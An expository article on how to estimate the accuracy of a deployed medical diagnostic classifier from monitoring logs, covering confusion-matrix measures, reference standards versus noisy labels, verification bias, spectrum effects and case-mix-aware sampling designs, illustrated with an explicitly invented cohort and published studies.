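# Estimating the accuracy of a deployed diagnostic classifier from monitoring data: sampling, reference standards and noisy labels

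## What monitoring data record and what they leave out

A diagnostic classifier is a program that takes data about a patient, such as a scan, a retinal photograph or a heart tracing, and predicts whether the patient has a particular condition. Most compute a score and flag the case as positive if the score passes a fixed threshold, leaving other cases unflagged. A classifier is deployed once it runs on patients in ordinary care. Most of the methods for evaluating such a program come from the literature on medical tests, which is much older than machine learning and in which the program would be called the index test.

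By the end of 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,430 medical devices that use AI. Scanners, patients and clinical habits change after a device is tested. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* that acceptable performance at validation does not guarantee acceptable performance later. Yet Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

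### An output for every case, a true status for few

The software around a classifier usually keeps a log. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes a thorough one, kept by a system that six hospitals have installed. For every run, the log stores the inputs, the output, the time, the model version and the clinician's interaction, but it cannot automatically store whether the patient had the condition.

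The nearest substitute in that log is a rating. Over 13 weeks at the Montreal Heart Institute in 2026, clinicians rated 14.9% of the reports that the models returned, and 78.1% of their 638 ratings were positive. That percentage does not measure accuracy. Of the 140 negative ratings, 24 concerned unclear or wordy text and 14 concerned delay, and a model that was always right could receive both complaints. The clinicians also chose which reports to rate. Kadoury and colleagues warn that clinicians look at flagged and discordant cases more often than at cases where everyone agrees, which biases the agreement rate. A radiologist interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) said of agree/disagree buttons that "you often click the errors rather than the normals".

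Data on patients' true status are scarce. Andersen and colleagues list ethical limits, lack of resources and delay as reasons, and better software will not remove these. A doctor cannot justify an invasive test on a healthy-looking patient just to audit a program, and a condition may take months to become apparent. Experts can sometimes settle the diagnosis by re-reading an image, but someone has to pay for their time. According to *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025), this is why the vast majority of retrospective evaluations cover only small subsets of the data.

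### The confusion matrix and its measures

If the true status of every case were known, the cases could be counted in a four-cell table called the confusion matrix. A true positive (TP) is a flagged case with the condition, and a false positive (FP) is a flagged case without it. A false negative (FN), or miss, is an unflagged case with the condition, and a true negative (TN) is an unflagged case without it.

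To illustrate the measures, we assume a cohort of 100,000 cases, 1% of which have the condition, and a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. These numbers are invented, and all the calculations on the cohort follow from them alone.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 (TP) | 4,950 (FP) | 5,750 |
| Unflagged | 200 (FN) | 94,050 (TN) | 94,250 |
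| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Five measures come out of the table:

- Sensitivity, the share of cases with the condition that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 800 / 1,000 = 80%.
- Specificity, the share of cases without the condition that it leaves unflagged: TN / (TN + FP) = 94,050 / 99,000 = 95%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that have the condition: TP / (TP + FP) = 800 / 5,750 = 13.9%.
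- Negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged cases that do not have it: TN / (TN + FN) = 94,050 / 94,250 = 99.8%.
- Prevalence, the share of all cases that have the condition: (TP + FN) / all cases = 1,000 / 100,000 = 1%.

Sensitivity and specificity each look down a column of the table, so the balance between the two columns does not enter the arithmetic. (Both can still differ from one setting to another, because some groups of patients are harder to classify.) The predictive values look along a row and mix the columns, so they depend heavily on prevalence:

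PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If prevalence were 10%, the same invented classifier would have a PPV of 64% instead of 13.9%. A good classifier can therefore have a low PPV. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help* describes a tool for detecting unsuspected clots in the lungs of cancer patients, with a sensitivity of 97.3% and a specificity of 97.7%. Only 1.3% of the patients had a clot, and 68 of the tool's 104 alerts were false.

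A high NPV, by contrast, can make a classifier look better than it is when few patients are sick. The invented classifier misses one sick patient in five and still has an NPV of 99.8%, though even a program that never flagged anyone would have an NPV of 99.0%. The same happens with real data. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reports an NPV of 99.7% for collapsed lung in a sample where 4 of 346 chest radiographs showed one and the AI found three of the four. The overall share of correct calls is an even worse summary, because it is lower for the invented classifier (94.9%) than for the program that never flags anyone (99%).

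### Gold standards, reference standards and noisy labels

Filling in the matrix requires deciding which cases have the condition, and the methods for doing so vary greatly in quality. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), the main reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies, defines the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. In its terms, a gold standard would be a reference standard without error, though in practice it is one that investigators agree to treat as error-free. A noisy label is easier to obtain and exists for many cases but is sometimes wrong, such as a billing code or a diagnosis that a program has extracted from a written report. Verification means applying the reference standard to a case. AI researchers often write "ground truth" where the medical literature has "reference standard", as Mermel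 (2021) notes in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*. The phrase "ground truth" makes it easy to forget that the standard can be wrong.

Apical periodontitis, an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root, provides examples of a gold standard, an imperfect reference standard and a noisy label. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) compiles the figures given here. The gold standard is examination of the tissue under a microscope, which in detection studies requires cadavers. In a living patient, a reasonable reference standard is cone-beam computed tomography, a three-dimensional X-ray scan, read by specialists who don't know the classifier's output. It is good but imperfect, with a sensitivity of 89% against tissue examination in human cadaver jaws.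 The noisy label is a clinician's reading of an ordinary dental radiograph. In the same jaws, a single digital radiograph had a sensitivity of 27%.

Reports written in routine care are the most convenient source of labels in radiology. Most of the 16 radiologists in the study by Chow and colleagues had no live monitoring yet, and the most common method among the group was to compare the AI's results with the radiology report by hand. Language models now read reports in bulk. Flanders (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, had nine language-model agents read the conclusions of 29,766 head-scan reports for mentions of bleeding. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a registry that uses a language model to extract the finding from each report and then compares it with the classifier's output. ACR (2026) lists twelve uses, from bleeding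 in the skull to breast density. The label can be wrong because the radiologist missed the finding or because the model misread the report, so ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* call it "surrogate ground truth".

### Accuracy and agreement

When the comparator is not a reference standard, the formulas for sensitivity and specificity give a test's agreement with the comparator, not its accuracy. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) therefore recommends calling the results positive percent agreement and negative percent agreement. It illustrates the reason with 220 hypothetical subjects, each of whom has a result from a new test, a result from an imperfect comparator, and a true status from a reference standard.

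| New test | Comparator | Subjects | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

Against the comparator, the new test has a positive agreement of 40/44, or 90.9%, and a negative agreement of 171/176, or 97.2%. Against the reference standard, its sensitivity is 44/51, or 86.3%, and its specificity is 168/169, or 99.4%. Positive agreement therefore overstates the test's sensitivity, while negative agreement understates its specificity. The two methods agree on 211 subjects but are both wrong about seven of them, six of whom have the condition. They disagree on nine, and the new test is right in eight of those. The first three columns alone don't show which results are wrong.

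Agreement can also change when neither method has changed. When the FDA repeats the example with four times as many subjects free of the condition, positive agreement falls from 90.9% to 76.8%. A difference between a site's agreement rate and the national average may therefore reflect a difference in prevalence.

Published work often ignores the distinction between agreement and accuracy. Of the 44 dental AI studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary examined, 34 took their labels from a human reading of the same image the model saw, or from an undetermined source. One commercial product family had a sensitivity of 92.3% in a study that compared it with two readers of the same radiographs, and 47.9% in another that used blinded cone-beam scans. The studies also differed in size, design and patients (the first had 20 radiographs), so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the reference standard.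 *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* scored a classifier against labels from text-mined reports and gave the results as sensitivity and specificity. Because the reports might have missed fractures, the study also checked CT scans for 11 cases in which the AI had flagged a fracture that the report did not mention. ACR's registry uses the more careful term "concordance".

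What counts as a reference standard is open to some argument, because the FDA acknowledges that opinion and practice in the medical, laboratory and regulatory community determine it. A profession could therefore, in principle, designate the radiologist's report as the reference standard. That would allow the use of the word "sensitivity", but it would not reveal any lesions that the radiologist had missed.

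### Three questions about any estimate

Whether an accuracy estimate from monitoring data can be trusted depends on which cases were included, which of those someone checked, and how often the checks are wrong.

*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a retinal classifier used in a program that had screened about 600,000 people for eye disease caused by diabetes. It estimated the classifier's sensitivity for severe disease at 97.0% and its specificity at 96.4%. The investigators randomly selected images from 45 sites, roughly once a quarter, without regard to the classifier's output. Three ophthalmologists graded each image, and the study kept only those on which all three reached consensus. The main analysis also excluded ungradable photographs, which made up 13.1% of the sample. Requiring consensus probably makes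 the check more reliable, but it also drops images that are likely to be hard for the classifier. The figures are therefore good evidence of accuracy on clear photographs with a settled diagnosis, but somewhat weaker evidence of accuracy across everyone screened.

Other studies check cases far less evenly. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three classifiers assessed 3,902 head scans for bleeding. All five called 3,517 of the scans negative. Only the other 385 went to adjudication, which confirmed 176 bleeds. Any bleed that all five missed would remain undetected among the 3,517. Using five assessors may keep such cases rare, but it helps less if they tend to miss the same subtle bleeds. A hospital that reviews only the scans its one classifier flags lacks the protection of multiple assessors.

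### Reviewing only the flagged cases

Suppose the hospital with the invented cohort does exactly this, and does it perfectly. Experts apply a gold standard to all 5,750 flagged cases, confirm 800 and reject 4,950. The PPV is 13.9%, and it is correct. But the review has filled only the top row of the matrix. Of the 94,250 unflagged cases the hospital knows the total and nothing about how it divides into misses and true negatives. The review would have come out the same under any of these divisions:

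| Missed cases (FN) | Prevalence | PPV | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 13.9% | 100% | 95.0% |
| 200 | 1.0% | 13.9% | 80% | 95.0% |
| 800 | 1.6% | 13.9% | 50% | 95.0% |
| 3,200 | 4.0% | 13.9% | 20% | 94.8% |

Sensitivity ranges from 100% down to 20% across the rows, although the hospital's data are the same in each. Specificity hardly changes, but only because every row assumes that the condition is rare. The flagged cases cannot establish this, since they imply a prevalence of at least 800 in 100,000 but set no useful upper limit. A hospital that knows from another source that the condition is rare can estimate specificity fairly well, but it still knows almost nothing about sensitivity.

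Applying the formulas only to the reviewed cases gives meaningless estimates. All of these cases were flagged, so sensitivity comes out as 800/800, or 100%, and specificity as 0/4,950, or 0%. The sensitivity figure is more dangerous because it looks like a good result, whereas the specificity figure is absurd enough that someone will notice.

*Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography* examined how well an AI detected unsuspected lung clots on heart scans. The AI flagged 27 of 1,534 scans, of which the investigators counted 22 as true clots and five as false alarms, a PPV of 81%. For the 1,507 unflagged scans, they relied on text-mined reports, and nobody re-read the scans. None of the reports mentioned a clot, but this is weak evidence that the AI missed none, because the original radiologists had overlooked 10 of the 22 known clots.

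Investigators who can review only flagged cases do better to report measures that such a review supports. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, on a system that looks for mistakes in written reports, gives the PPV and the number of confirmed errors per 1,000 reports. For the invented cohort, the second figure would be 8 per 1,000. Estimating sensitivity also requires reviewers to examine unflagged cases. The 200 misses make up about one in 471 of these, and how many cases reviewers must examine to find them depends heavily on how they draw their sample.

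## Deciding which population and mix of cases the estimate describes

Before drawing a sample, the investigators have to decide what it should represent, because a classifier's sensitivity can vary widely with the group of patients, the way cases are counted and the threshold. A full description of the target might be "sensitivity for bleeding in the skull, per scan, at the threshold in use since March, among all adult emergency head scans at three named hospitals from April to June."

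### Population, threshold and period

The right population depends on the decision the estimate will inform. A hospital deciding whether to keep a classifier needs to know its accuracy on every case it runs on, including blurred images and patients with several diseases at once. Exclusions that seem routine can change the estimate. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe an analysis of CT scans of the heart's arteries, some of them unreadable. Counting every unreadable result as a miss or a false alarm gave an area under the curve of 0.93, while other ways of handling these results, such as dropping them, gave 0.96 to 0.99. The area under the curve is the probability that a test ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it.

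Counting every unreadable result as an error understates the performance of a screening programme that sends all such patients to a specialist, because the programme does not miss them. Reporting the cases the classifier could not grade in a third row of the confusion matrix lets readers apply the counting rule that suits their own clinic.

Investigators also need to set the threshold in advance. Pavlou and colleagues point out that choosing it after seeing the results tends to overstate the test's accuracy, especially in a small sample. If a hospital lowered its threshold in May, the flags from before and after the change come from what are effectively two different tests. If the log includes the scores, investigators can apply one threshold to the whole period.

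A long study period yields more cases with the condition but may average over changes such as a new scanner or a winter surge of chest infections. A very recent period may leave too little time for the true diagnoses to emerge. Investigators should choose the period before looking at the results, because otherwise they could pick the one in which the classifier performed best.

### Counting images, patients or visits

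The sensitivity estimated from a log can depend on what counts as a case. Suppose that the 100,000 cases in the invented cohort are retinal photographs, one of each eye of 50,000 patients. The 1,000 photographs that show the condition come from 600 patients, of whom 400 have it in both eyes and 200 in one.

| Eyes affected | Affected eyes flagged | Patients | Affected photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
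| Both | 2 | 280 | 560 |
| Both | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Both | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 140 | 140 |
| One | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Total | | 600 | 800 |

Sensitivity is 80% (800/1,000) per photograph. It is 86.7% (520/600) per patient if flagging at least one affected eye counts as success. The classifier has two chances to find the condition in most patients with two affected eyes.

Specificity, by contrast, can be lower per patient than per photograph, because either of a healthy patient's two photographs can raise a false alarm. The classifier flags 5% of healthy photographs. It would flag 5% of healthy patients if false alarms always affected both of a patient's photographs, and 10% if they never did, so specificity per patient lies between 90% and 95%.

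A programme that refers people to a clinic needs the figure per patient, while anyone who relies on the result for a particular eye needs the figure per photograph. Both figures also need a rule for counting errors that happen to lead to the right referral. Among the 60 patients whose single affected eye the classifier missed, about three would have their healthy eye flagged and so reach the clinic, even though the classifier had misread both photographs.

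Counting by visit gives frequent attenders extra weight. A patient with a chronic condition who attends four times contributes four positive cases. The classifier may well make the same mistake at every visit, so 400 visits by 100 patients contain less information than single visits by 400 patients. The calculations below treat each case as a separate patient.

### Sensitivity and specificity as averages

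Once the investigators have fixed the population, they have also fixed its case mix, which is the range of easy and hard cases among patients with the condition and among those without it. Sensitivity is an average over the kinds of positive case, weighted by how common each kind is. With two kinds, the formula is:

sensitivity = (share obvious × detection rate for obvious cases) + (share subtle × detection rate for subtle cases)

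Specificity is likewise an average over the kinds of negative case. Some negatives are ordinary, and others are lookalikes, such as a calcium deposit that resembles fresh blood on a head scan. Suppose the invented classifier detects 95% of obvious positives and 65% of subtle ones, and correctly classifies 98% of ordinary negatives and 68% of lookalikes.

| Measure | Case mix | Calculation | Result |
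|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Half obvious, half subtle | 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 65% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | Nine in ten obvious | 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 65% | 92% |
| Specificity | One in ten a lookalike | 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% | 95% |
| Specificity | Half lookalikes | 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 68% | 83% |

All four rows describe the same program. Its sensitivity was 80% and its specificity 95% in the original cohort, which had an even mix of positives and one lookalike in every ten negatives. Another hospital using the same software could correctly report 92% and 83% with a different mix of cases.

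A small group can account for most of the errors. The original cohort has 9,900 lookalikes among its 99,000 negatives, and they account for 3,168 of the 4,950 false alarms. A test set without lookalikes would therefore miss almost two-thirds of the false alarms that clinicians see.

### Severe cases and healthy controls

Ransohoff and Feinstein drew attention to this problem in 1978, when they asked why many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after early optimism. Their examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection. One of the main faults they identified was that studies had included too narrow a range of patients, both with and without the disease. Later writers called this "spectrum bias". Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer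 "spectrum effect", because a test's accuracy really does vary between groups of patients. Bias arises when one group's figure is applied to another.

The narrowest range usually comes from a case-control design, in which investigators separately recruit patients known to have the condition and people known not to have it. Rutjes (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, calls the separate sampling schemes "gates". Because such a study does not start with patients whose status is unknown, it tends to pick people whose status is clearer than it would be in practice, as the textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* explains.

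Pavlou and colleagues note that AI developers still typically use case-control sets for a first validation, because these sets are convenient and make it easier to establish a reference standard. The sets may lack diseases that imitate the target condition. If the developers of the invented classifier had tested it only on obvious cases and ordinary negatives, they would have found a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. At 1% prevalence, these figures imply a PPV of 32%, more than twice the true 13.9%.

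Two large empirical studies have tried to measure the inflation. Both combined sensitivity and specificity into the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a flag among cases with the condition divided by the odds of a flag among cases without it. For the invented classifier, this is (800/200) / (4,950/94,050), or 76. In the mix where nine in ten positives are obvious, it is about 219, or 2.9 times as high.

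In the earlier study, published in 1999, Lijmer and colleagues collected 184 original studies of 218 diagnostic tests and used regression to compare studies of a given test that had a particular design fault with those that did not. Studies that compared diseased patients with a separate control group had diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of a clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). In the invented cohort, changing from an even mix of positives to one with few subtle cases has roughly the same effect.

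In 2006, Rutjes and colleagues analysed 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which Lijmer's group had used. They examined 15 design features together to separate the effect of each from the others. Studies with severe cases and healthy controls had odds ratios 4.9 times as high, but the confidence interval was wide (0.6 to 37) because only five studies in two meta-analyses had this design. The inflation was severe in the meta-analysis of a blood test for infection and much smaller in the meta-analysis of an alcohol questionnaire. The 2006 result alone is therefore compatible with no inflation, and the case against the design rests more on the 1999 figure and the arithmetic of case mix.

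Not every test shows the effect. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled nine studies of Xpert, a rapid genetic test for tuberculosis. Four of them had enrolled controls who were not suspected of having the disease, and excluding those four made little difference to the results. The remaining five gave a sensitivity of 80%, but the interval ran from 59% to 92%, so considerable inflation could have gone undetected. A test for a bacterium's genes may also be less likely to mistake other conditions for its target disease than a program that reads scans.

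Milder forms of selection also affect accuracy estimates. Rutjes and colleagues found odds ratios 1.5 times as high in studies that had not enrolled patients consecutively. Pavlou and colleagues give the example of ultrasound for clots in the leg veins. A study of consecutive patients found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89% when emergency clinicians did the scans, whereas studies of non-consecutive patients reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of at least 91.8%. The non-consecutive studies may have left out complicated patients or ambiguous scans.

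Clinical researchers often enrol consecutive patients because they lack the complete list of eligible patients that random sampling requires. A hospital with a deployed classifier usually has that list in the classifier's log, so it has little excuse for using a convenience sample.

### Why accuracy can vary with prevalence

Although prevalence does not enter the formulas for sensitivity and specificity, both often vary with it in published studies. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about one in three of which showed a statistically significant association with prevalence. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point increase in prevalence. Leeflang, Bossuyt and Irwig divide the possible reasons into real and artefactual ones in *Sensitivity and specificity do vary with disease prevalence*.

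A real difference in sensitivity and specificity arises when whatever raises prevalence also changes the case mix, as referral can. Suppose family doctors send patients to a specialist clinic only when their symptoms suggest the condition. Prevalence at the clinic is 10%, and nine in ten of the positives are obvious. Half of the negatives are lookalikes, because doctors also refer patients whose similar symptoms have another cause. The invented classifier then has a sensitivity of 92%, a specificity of 83% and a PPV of 37.6%. Adjusting only for prevalence, with the original sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95%, would have predicted a PPV of 64%.

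Many conditions have no sharp boundary between obvious and subtle cases. Diabetes, for instance, begins at a set level of blood glucose, and a slightly inaccurate measurement is most likely to misclassify people close to that level. When Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated such a condition and lowered the average level in the population, fewer people had the disease, and a larger share of those who did were only just above the cutoff. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose, by up to about 30 percentage points across the prevalences they tried.

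A later simulation used a population with two well-separated groups, one healthy and one clearly ill. At a prevalence of 20%, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%, compared with 85% and 95% in the original simulation at the same prevalence. Knowing the prevalence was therefore not enough to predict accuracy, because accuracy depended on how many people were near the cutoff.

Lu, Platt and Dendukuri (2025), in *Examining the Association between Estimated Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, worked out which causal arrangements produce the association. They drew directed acyclic graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, and for each arrangement simulated 10,000 studies of 500 subjects. The results with a perfect reference standard separate two situations that are easy to confuse:

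- The test is less accurate in one subgroup, but belonging to that subgroup has no bearing on who has the condition. Accuracy still differs between studies, because the subgroup's size does, but its correlation with prevalence was negligible (−0.004 for sensitivity).
- The test is less sensitive in one subgroup, and belonging to it also raises the risk of the condition. Sensitivity then fell as prevalence rose, with a correlation of −0.60.

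HIV is their example of a shared cause. It makes children more likely to develop tuberculosis and weakens the immune reaction that the tuberculin skin test detects. So where HIV is common, tuberculosis will be more common and the skin test less sensitive.

Lu and colleagues call such an association spurious, which is right in the sense that prevalence does not cause the loss of sensitivity. But sensitivity really is lower at a clinic that treats many children with HIV, and adjusting the estimate to remove the difference would mislead the clinic's doctors. Lu and colleagues suggest reporting accuracy separately for each subgroup, which avoids this problem.

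Artefacts, by contrast, change the estimates without changing the test's true accuracy. In the same simulations, an imperfect reference standard produced strong correlations for a test whose sensitivity and specificity never changed. Selective verification biased the estimates but did not create a correlation by itself. Human readers may also call more images abnormal when they have been seeing a lot of disease. A program with a fixed threshold does not drift in this way, but the people who label its cases might.

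It is hard for a hospital to predict which way its accuracy will differ from a published figure. Referral is usually expected to raise sensitivity, because the disease is more advanced, and to lower specificity, because the patients without the disease resemble those with it. An analysis of 6,909 accuracy studies, which Lu and colleagues cite, found higher sensitivity and lower specificity at higher prevalence on average, but the average is a poor guide to any one test. *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings* (Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 tests in patients before and after referral, using 156 studies. Sensitivity was 3 to 30 percentage points higher before referral for all seven signs and symptoms, the opposite of the expected direction, but 22 points lower before referral for ultrasound of the sinuses. Many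 of the confidence intervals overlapped, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but the study provides no rule for converting one setting's figures into another's.

*Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, for measurements that forecast an outcome. It models populations that differ in how common various groups of causes are. Sensitivity and specificity did not both stay the same in any of its scenarios, and either could rise or fall with prevalence. The predictive values stayed constant in only one scenario, in which the populations differed in a single group of causes. A difference in prevalence between a published study and the local log is therefore good reason to suspect a different case mix, but it does not show how to correct the published accuracy figures, so the hospital needs to sample its own cases.

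### When an enriched test set is useful

An enriched set contains more positives, or more hard cases, than ordinary practice. It cannot directly give the PPV for ordinary practice, because the people who build the set choose its proportion of positives. If the hypothetical classifier ran on 500 positives and 500 negatives, with the mix of cases within each group unchanged, 400 of its 425 flags would be correct, a PPV of 94% instead of 13.9%.

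Such a set is still useful for questions about particular kinds of case. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested general-purpose AI models on 50 difficult radiology cases. Its designers selected the cases to find the limits of the models' ability, and they acknowledge the resulting spectrum bias. A low score on such an exam does not estimate accuracy in routine work, but it can reveal weaknesses that a routine sample would miss because it would contain too few hard cases.

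Hospitals face the same shortage. A random sample of 1,000 cases from the invented cohort would contain about ten positives, of which about five would be subtle. With a file of 200 subtle cases, a hospital could estimate the classifier's detection rate on them as 65%, give or take 7 points. Running the same file before and after a software update would also show whether the new version was worse at subtle cases, however common they are in the clinic.

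In principle, the hospital can use the weighted average above to combine the detection rates from an enriched set with the local case mix. This works only if the subtle cases in the enriched set are about as hard to detect as those in the clinic. That is doubtful when they come from an archive of diagnosed patients, because the archive excludes cases that everyone missed.

The local mix is also hard to estimate, because an unbiased estimate requires positives from among the unflagged cases as well as the flagged ones. Of the 800 positives that the invented classifier flags, 475 (59%) are obvious, compared with 50% of all positives. A hospital that took the mix from its confirmed flags would calculate a sensitivity of 82.8% instead of 80%. This error is modest, but it would grow if the classifier were worse at subtle cases.

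### Comparing the reviewed cases with the log

After the review, the investigators can use the log, which covers every case, to check whether the cases they examined resemble the population they set out to describe. They can compare the two groups on anything the log records, but the score is the most useful because subtle positives and lookalikes tend to score closer to the threshold than clear-cut cases. They should make the comparison separately for flagged and unflagged cases. If 5% of all unflagged cases scored just below the threshold but 20% of the reviewed ones did, the reviewers have probably seen an unusually high share of misses. This is a serious problem if nobody noticed, but not if the investigators planned it and will weight the results accordingly.

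Site matters for a similar reason. Suppose two hospitals have equal numbers of positives, and the classifier's sensitivity is 88% at the first and 72% at the second, so overall sensitivity is 80%. If 90% of the reviewed positives come from the first hospital, perhaps because its images are easier to retrieve, the estimate will be 86.4%. The same comparison is useful for scanner model, software version and month.

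Some patient groups are harder to classify than others, so the mix of patients also affects the estimate. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, discuss chest X-ray classifiers that did worse in women than in men for some diseases, even when trained only on images of women. Breast tissue partly obscures the chest in these images, which may explain the gap. A review sample with too few women could therefore overstate accuracy for such a disease. Estimating accuracy separately for each group helps, but label errors can also contribute to a gap between groups. Petersen and colleagues cite evidence that label errors in standard chest X-ray datasets are most common in the oldest patients, which can make a classifier look worse in that group than it is.

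The size of a difference matters more than its statistical significance. With 100,000 cases in the log, a trivial difference can be significant if the review is large, and a damaging one may not be if the review is small. It also helps to compare the cases in the final analysis with those that the investigators selected but lost because an image was missing or the experts could not agree. If the lost cases cluster near the threshold, the estimate describes an easier population than the one intended.

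Comparing groups using the log cannot fully establish that they have the same mix of cases, because the log does not record which positives are subtle or which negatives look like positives. Groups that match on score, site, age and sex can still differ in how many of these cases they contain. Reviewers can partly fill this gap by grading each case's difficulty while they decide its true status. They should do so without seeing the classifier's output, since knowing that the classifier missed a case may tempt them to call it subtle.

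## Sampling flagged and unflagged cases for review

If investigators select cases at random and know each case's chance of selection, they can estimate how many of the unreviewed cases have the condition. They cannot do this as directly when clinicians decide whom to test. The calculations below assume that reviewers always reach the correct diagnosis, so sampling is the only source of error.

### A simple random sample

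The simplest design gives every case in the log the same chance of review, so the usual formulas for sensitivity and specificity apply without adjustment. When positives are rare, however, the sample may contain too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. A simple random sample of 1,000 cases from the invented cohort has enough negatives to estimate specificity as 95%, give or take 1.4 percentage points, but only about ten positives. If the classifier had flagged eight of ten, the estimated sensitivity would be 80%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97%. An exact interval is calculated directly from the binomial distribution, because the usual normal approximation is inaccurate with so few cases.

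Holtman, Berger and colleagues, in *Practical recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies in low prevalence situations*, give the standard formula for planning such a sample:

positives needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (margin of error)²

Dividing the result by the prevalence gives the total number of cases to review. In their example, inflammatory bowel disease affects about 1% of children who see a family doctor with chronic gut symptoms. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 points requires 61 children with the disease, so the cohort must include 6,146 children. The invented cohort has the same prevalence and sensitivity, so it needs the same number of reviews. A margin of 5 points would require four times as many, about 24,600.

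A hospital can also accumulate positives over time. Brant and colleagues pooled quarterly samples from about four and a half years of the Indian retinal programme. This gave them 146 cases of severe disease, about eight a quarter, and a 95% interval for sensitivity of 92.6% to 99.2%. But a pooled figure would be slow to reveal a recent decline.

### Sampling by output or by true status

Investigators can also give some groups of cases a higher chance of review than others. They can define the groups by the classifier's output or by the patients' true status, and this choice determines which accuracy measures they can estimate directly from the sample.

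Holtman and colleagues call sampling by output a two-phase design. Every patient has the test, then all who test positive and a random sample of those who test negative undergo the reference standard. This design suits a reference standard that is expensive or invasive. Sampling by true status is a nested case-control design. Investigators start with a cohort whose diagnoses are known, select all the patients with the condition and a random sample of those without it, and test only those patients. This saves effort when the test, rather than the reference standard, is expensive.

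| | Sampling by output | Sampling by true status |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for every case beforehand | The classifier's output | The true status |
| Correct without weighting | PPV and NPV | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Correct only after weighting | Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence | PPV and NPV |

A random sample of the unflagged cases can be used to estimate the NPV because, on average, it has the same proportion of misses as the whole unflagged row of the confusion matrix. Sensitivity can be estimated from a random sample of the cases that have the condition, since the proportion flagged is, on average, the same as in the whole positive column.

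*Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* tested sampling by true disease status in a cohort of patients with suspected deep vein clots. The estimates, averaged over 100 simulated samples, were similar to those from the full cohort. The design also gave valid predictive values because the size of the original cohort was known.

A hospital will usually have to sample cases by the classifier's output, because the log rarely records true status. Occasionally another programme supplies the true status later. *Minimally acceptable criteria and required sample size for an accuracy study* discusses a blood test during pregnancy for sickle cell disease in the fetus. It suggests that newborn screening might stand in for the reference standard in a nested case-control study, which would reduce the number of blood tests. A two-phase study would instead reduce the number of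 invasive prenatal procedures, and the planners may need to combine the two designs.

### Where the positives come from

A hospital can estimate sensitivity from a list of confirmed positives by calculating the share that the classifier flagged, but only if the flag did not influence who got onto the list. If doctors found all the positives because of a flag, the estimate is always 100%, as it is when only flagged cases are reviewed. The classifier could have missed a patient whose condition was found independently, for instance during surgery for something else, so the share of such patients it flagged is informative about its sensitivity.

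If an independent route identifies 30% of the positives in the invented cohort, regardless of the flag, it will find 240 flagged and 60 unflagged positives, which gives the correct sensitivity of 80%. But if a flag prompts further tests, so that 60% of the flagged positives and only 20% of the unflagged ones reach the list, the list will contain 480 flagged and 40 unflagged positives, and sensitivity will appear to be 92%. Even a route that ignores the flag can make sensitivity look too high if it mostly finds obvious cases, which the classifier is also more likely to flag.

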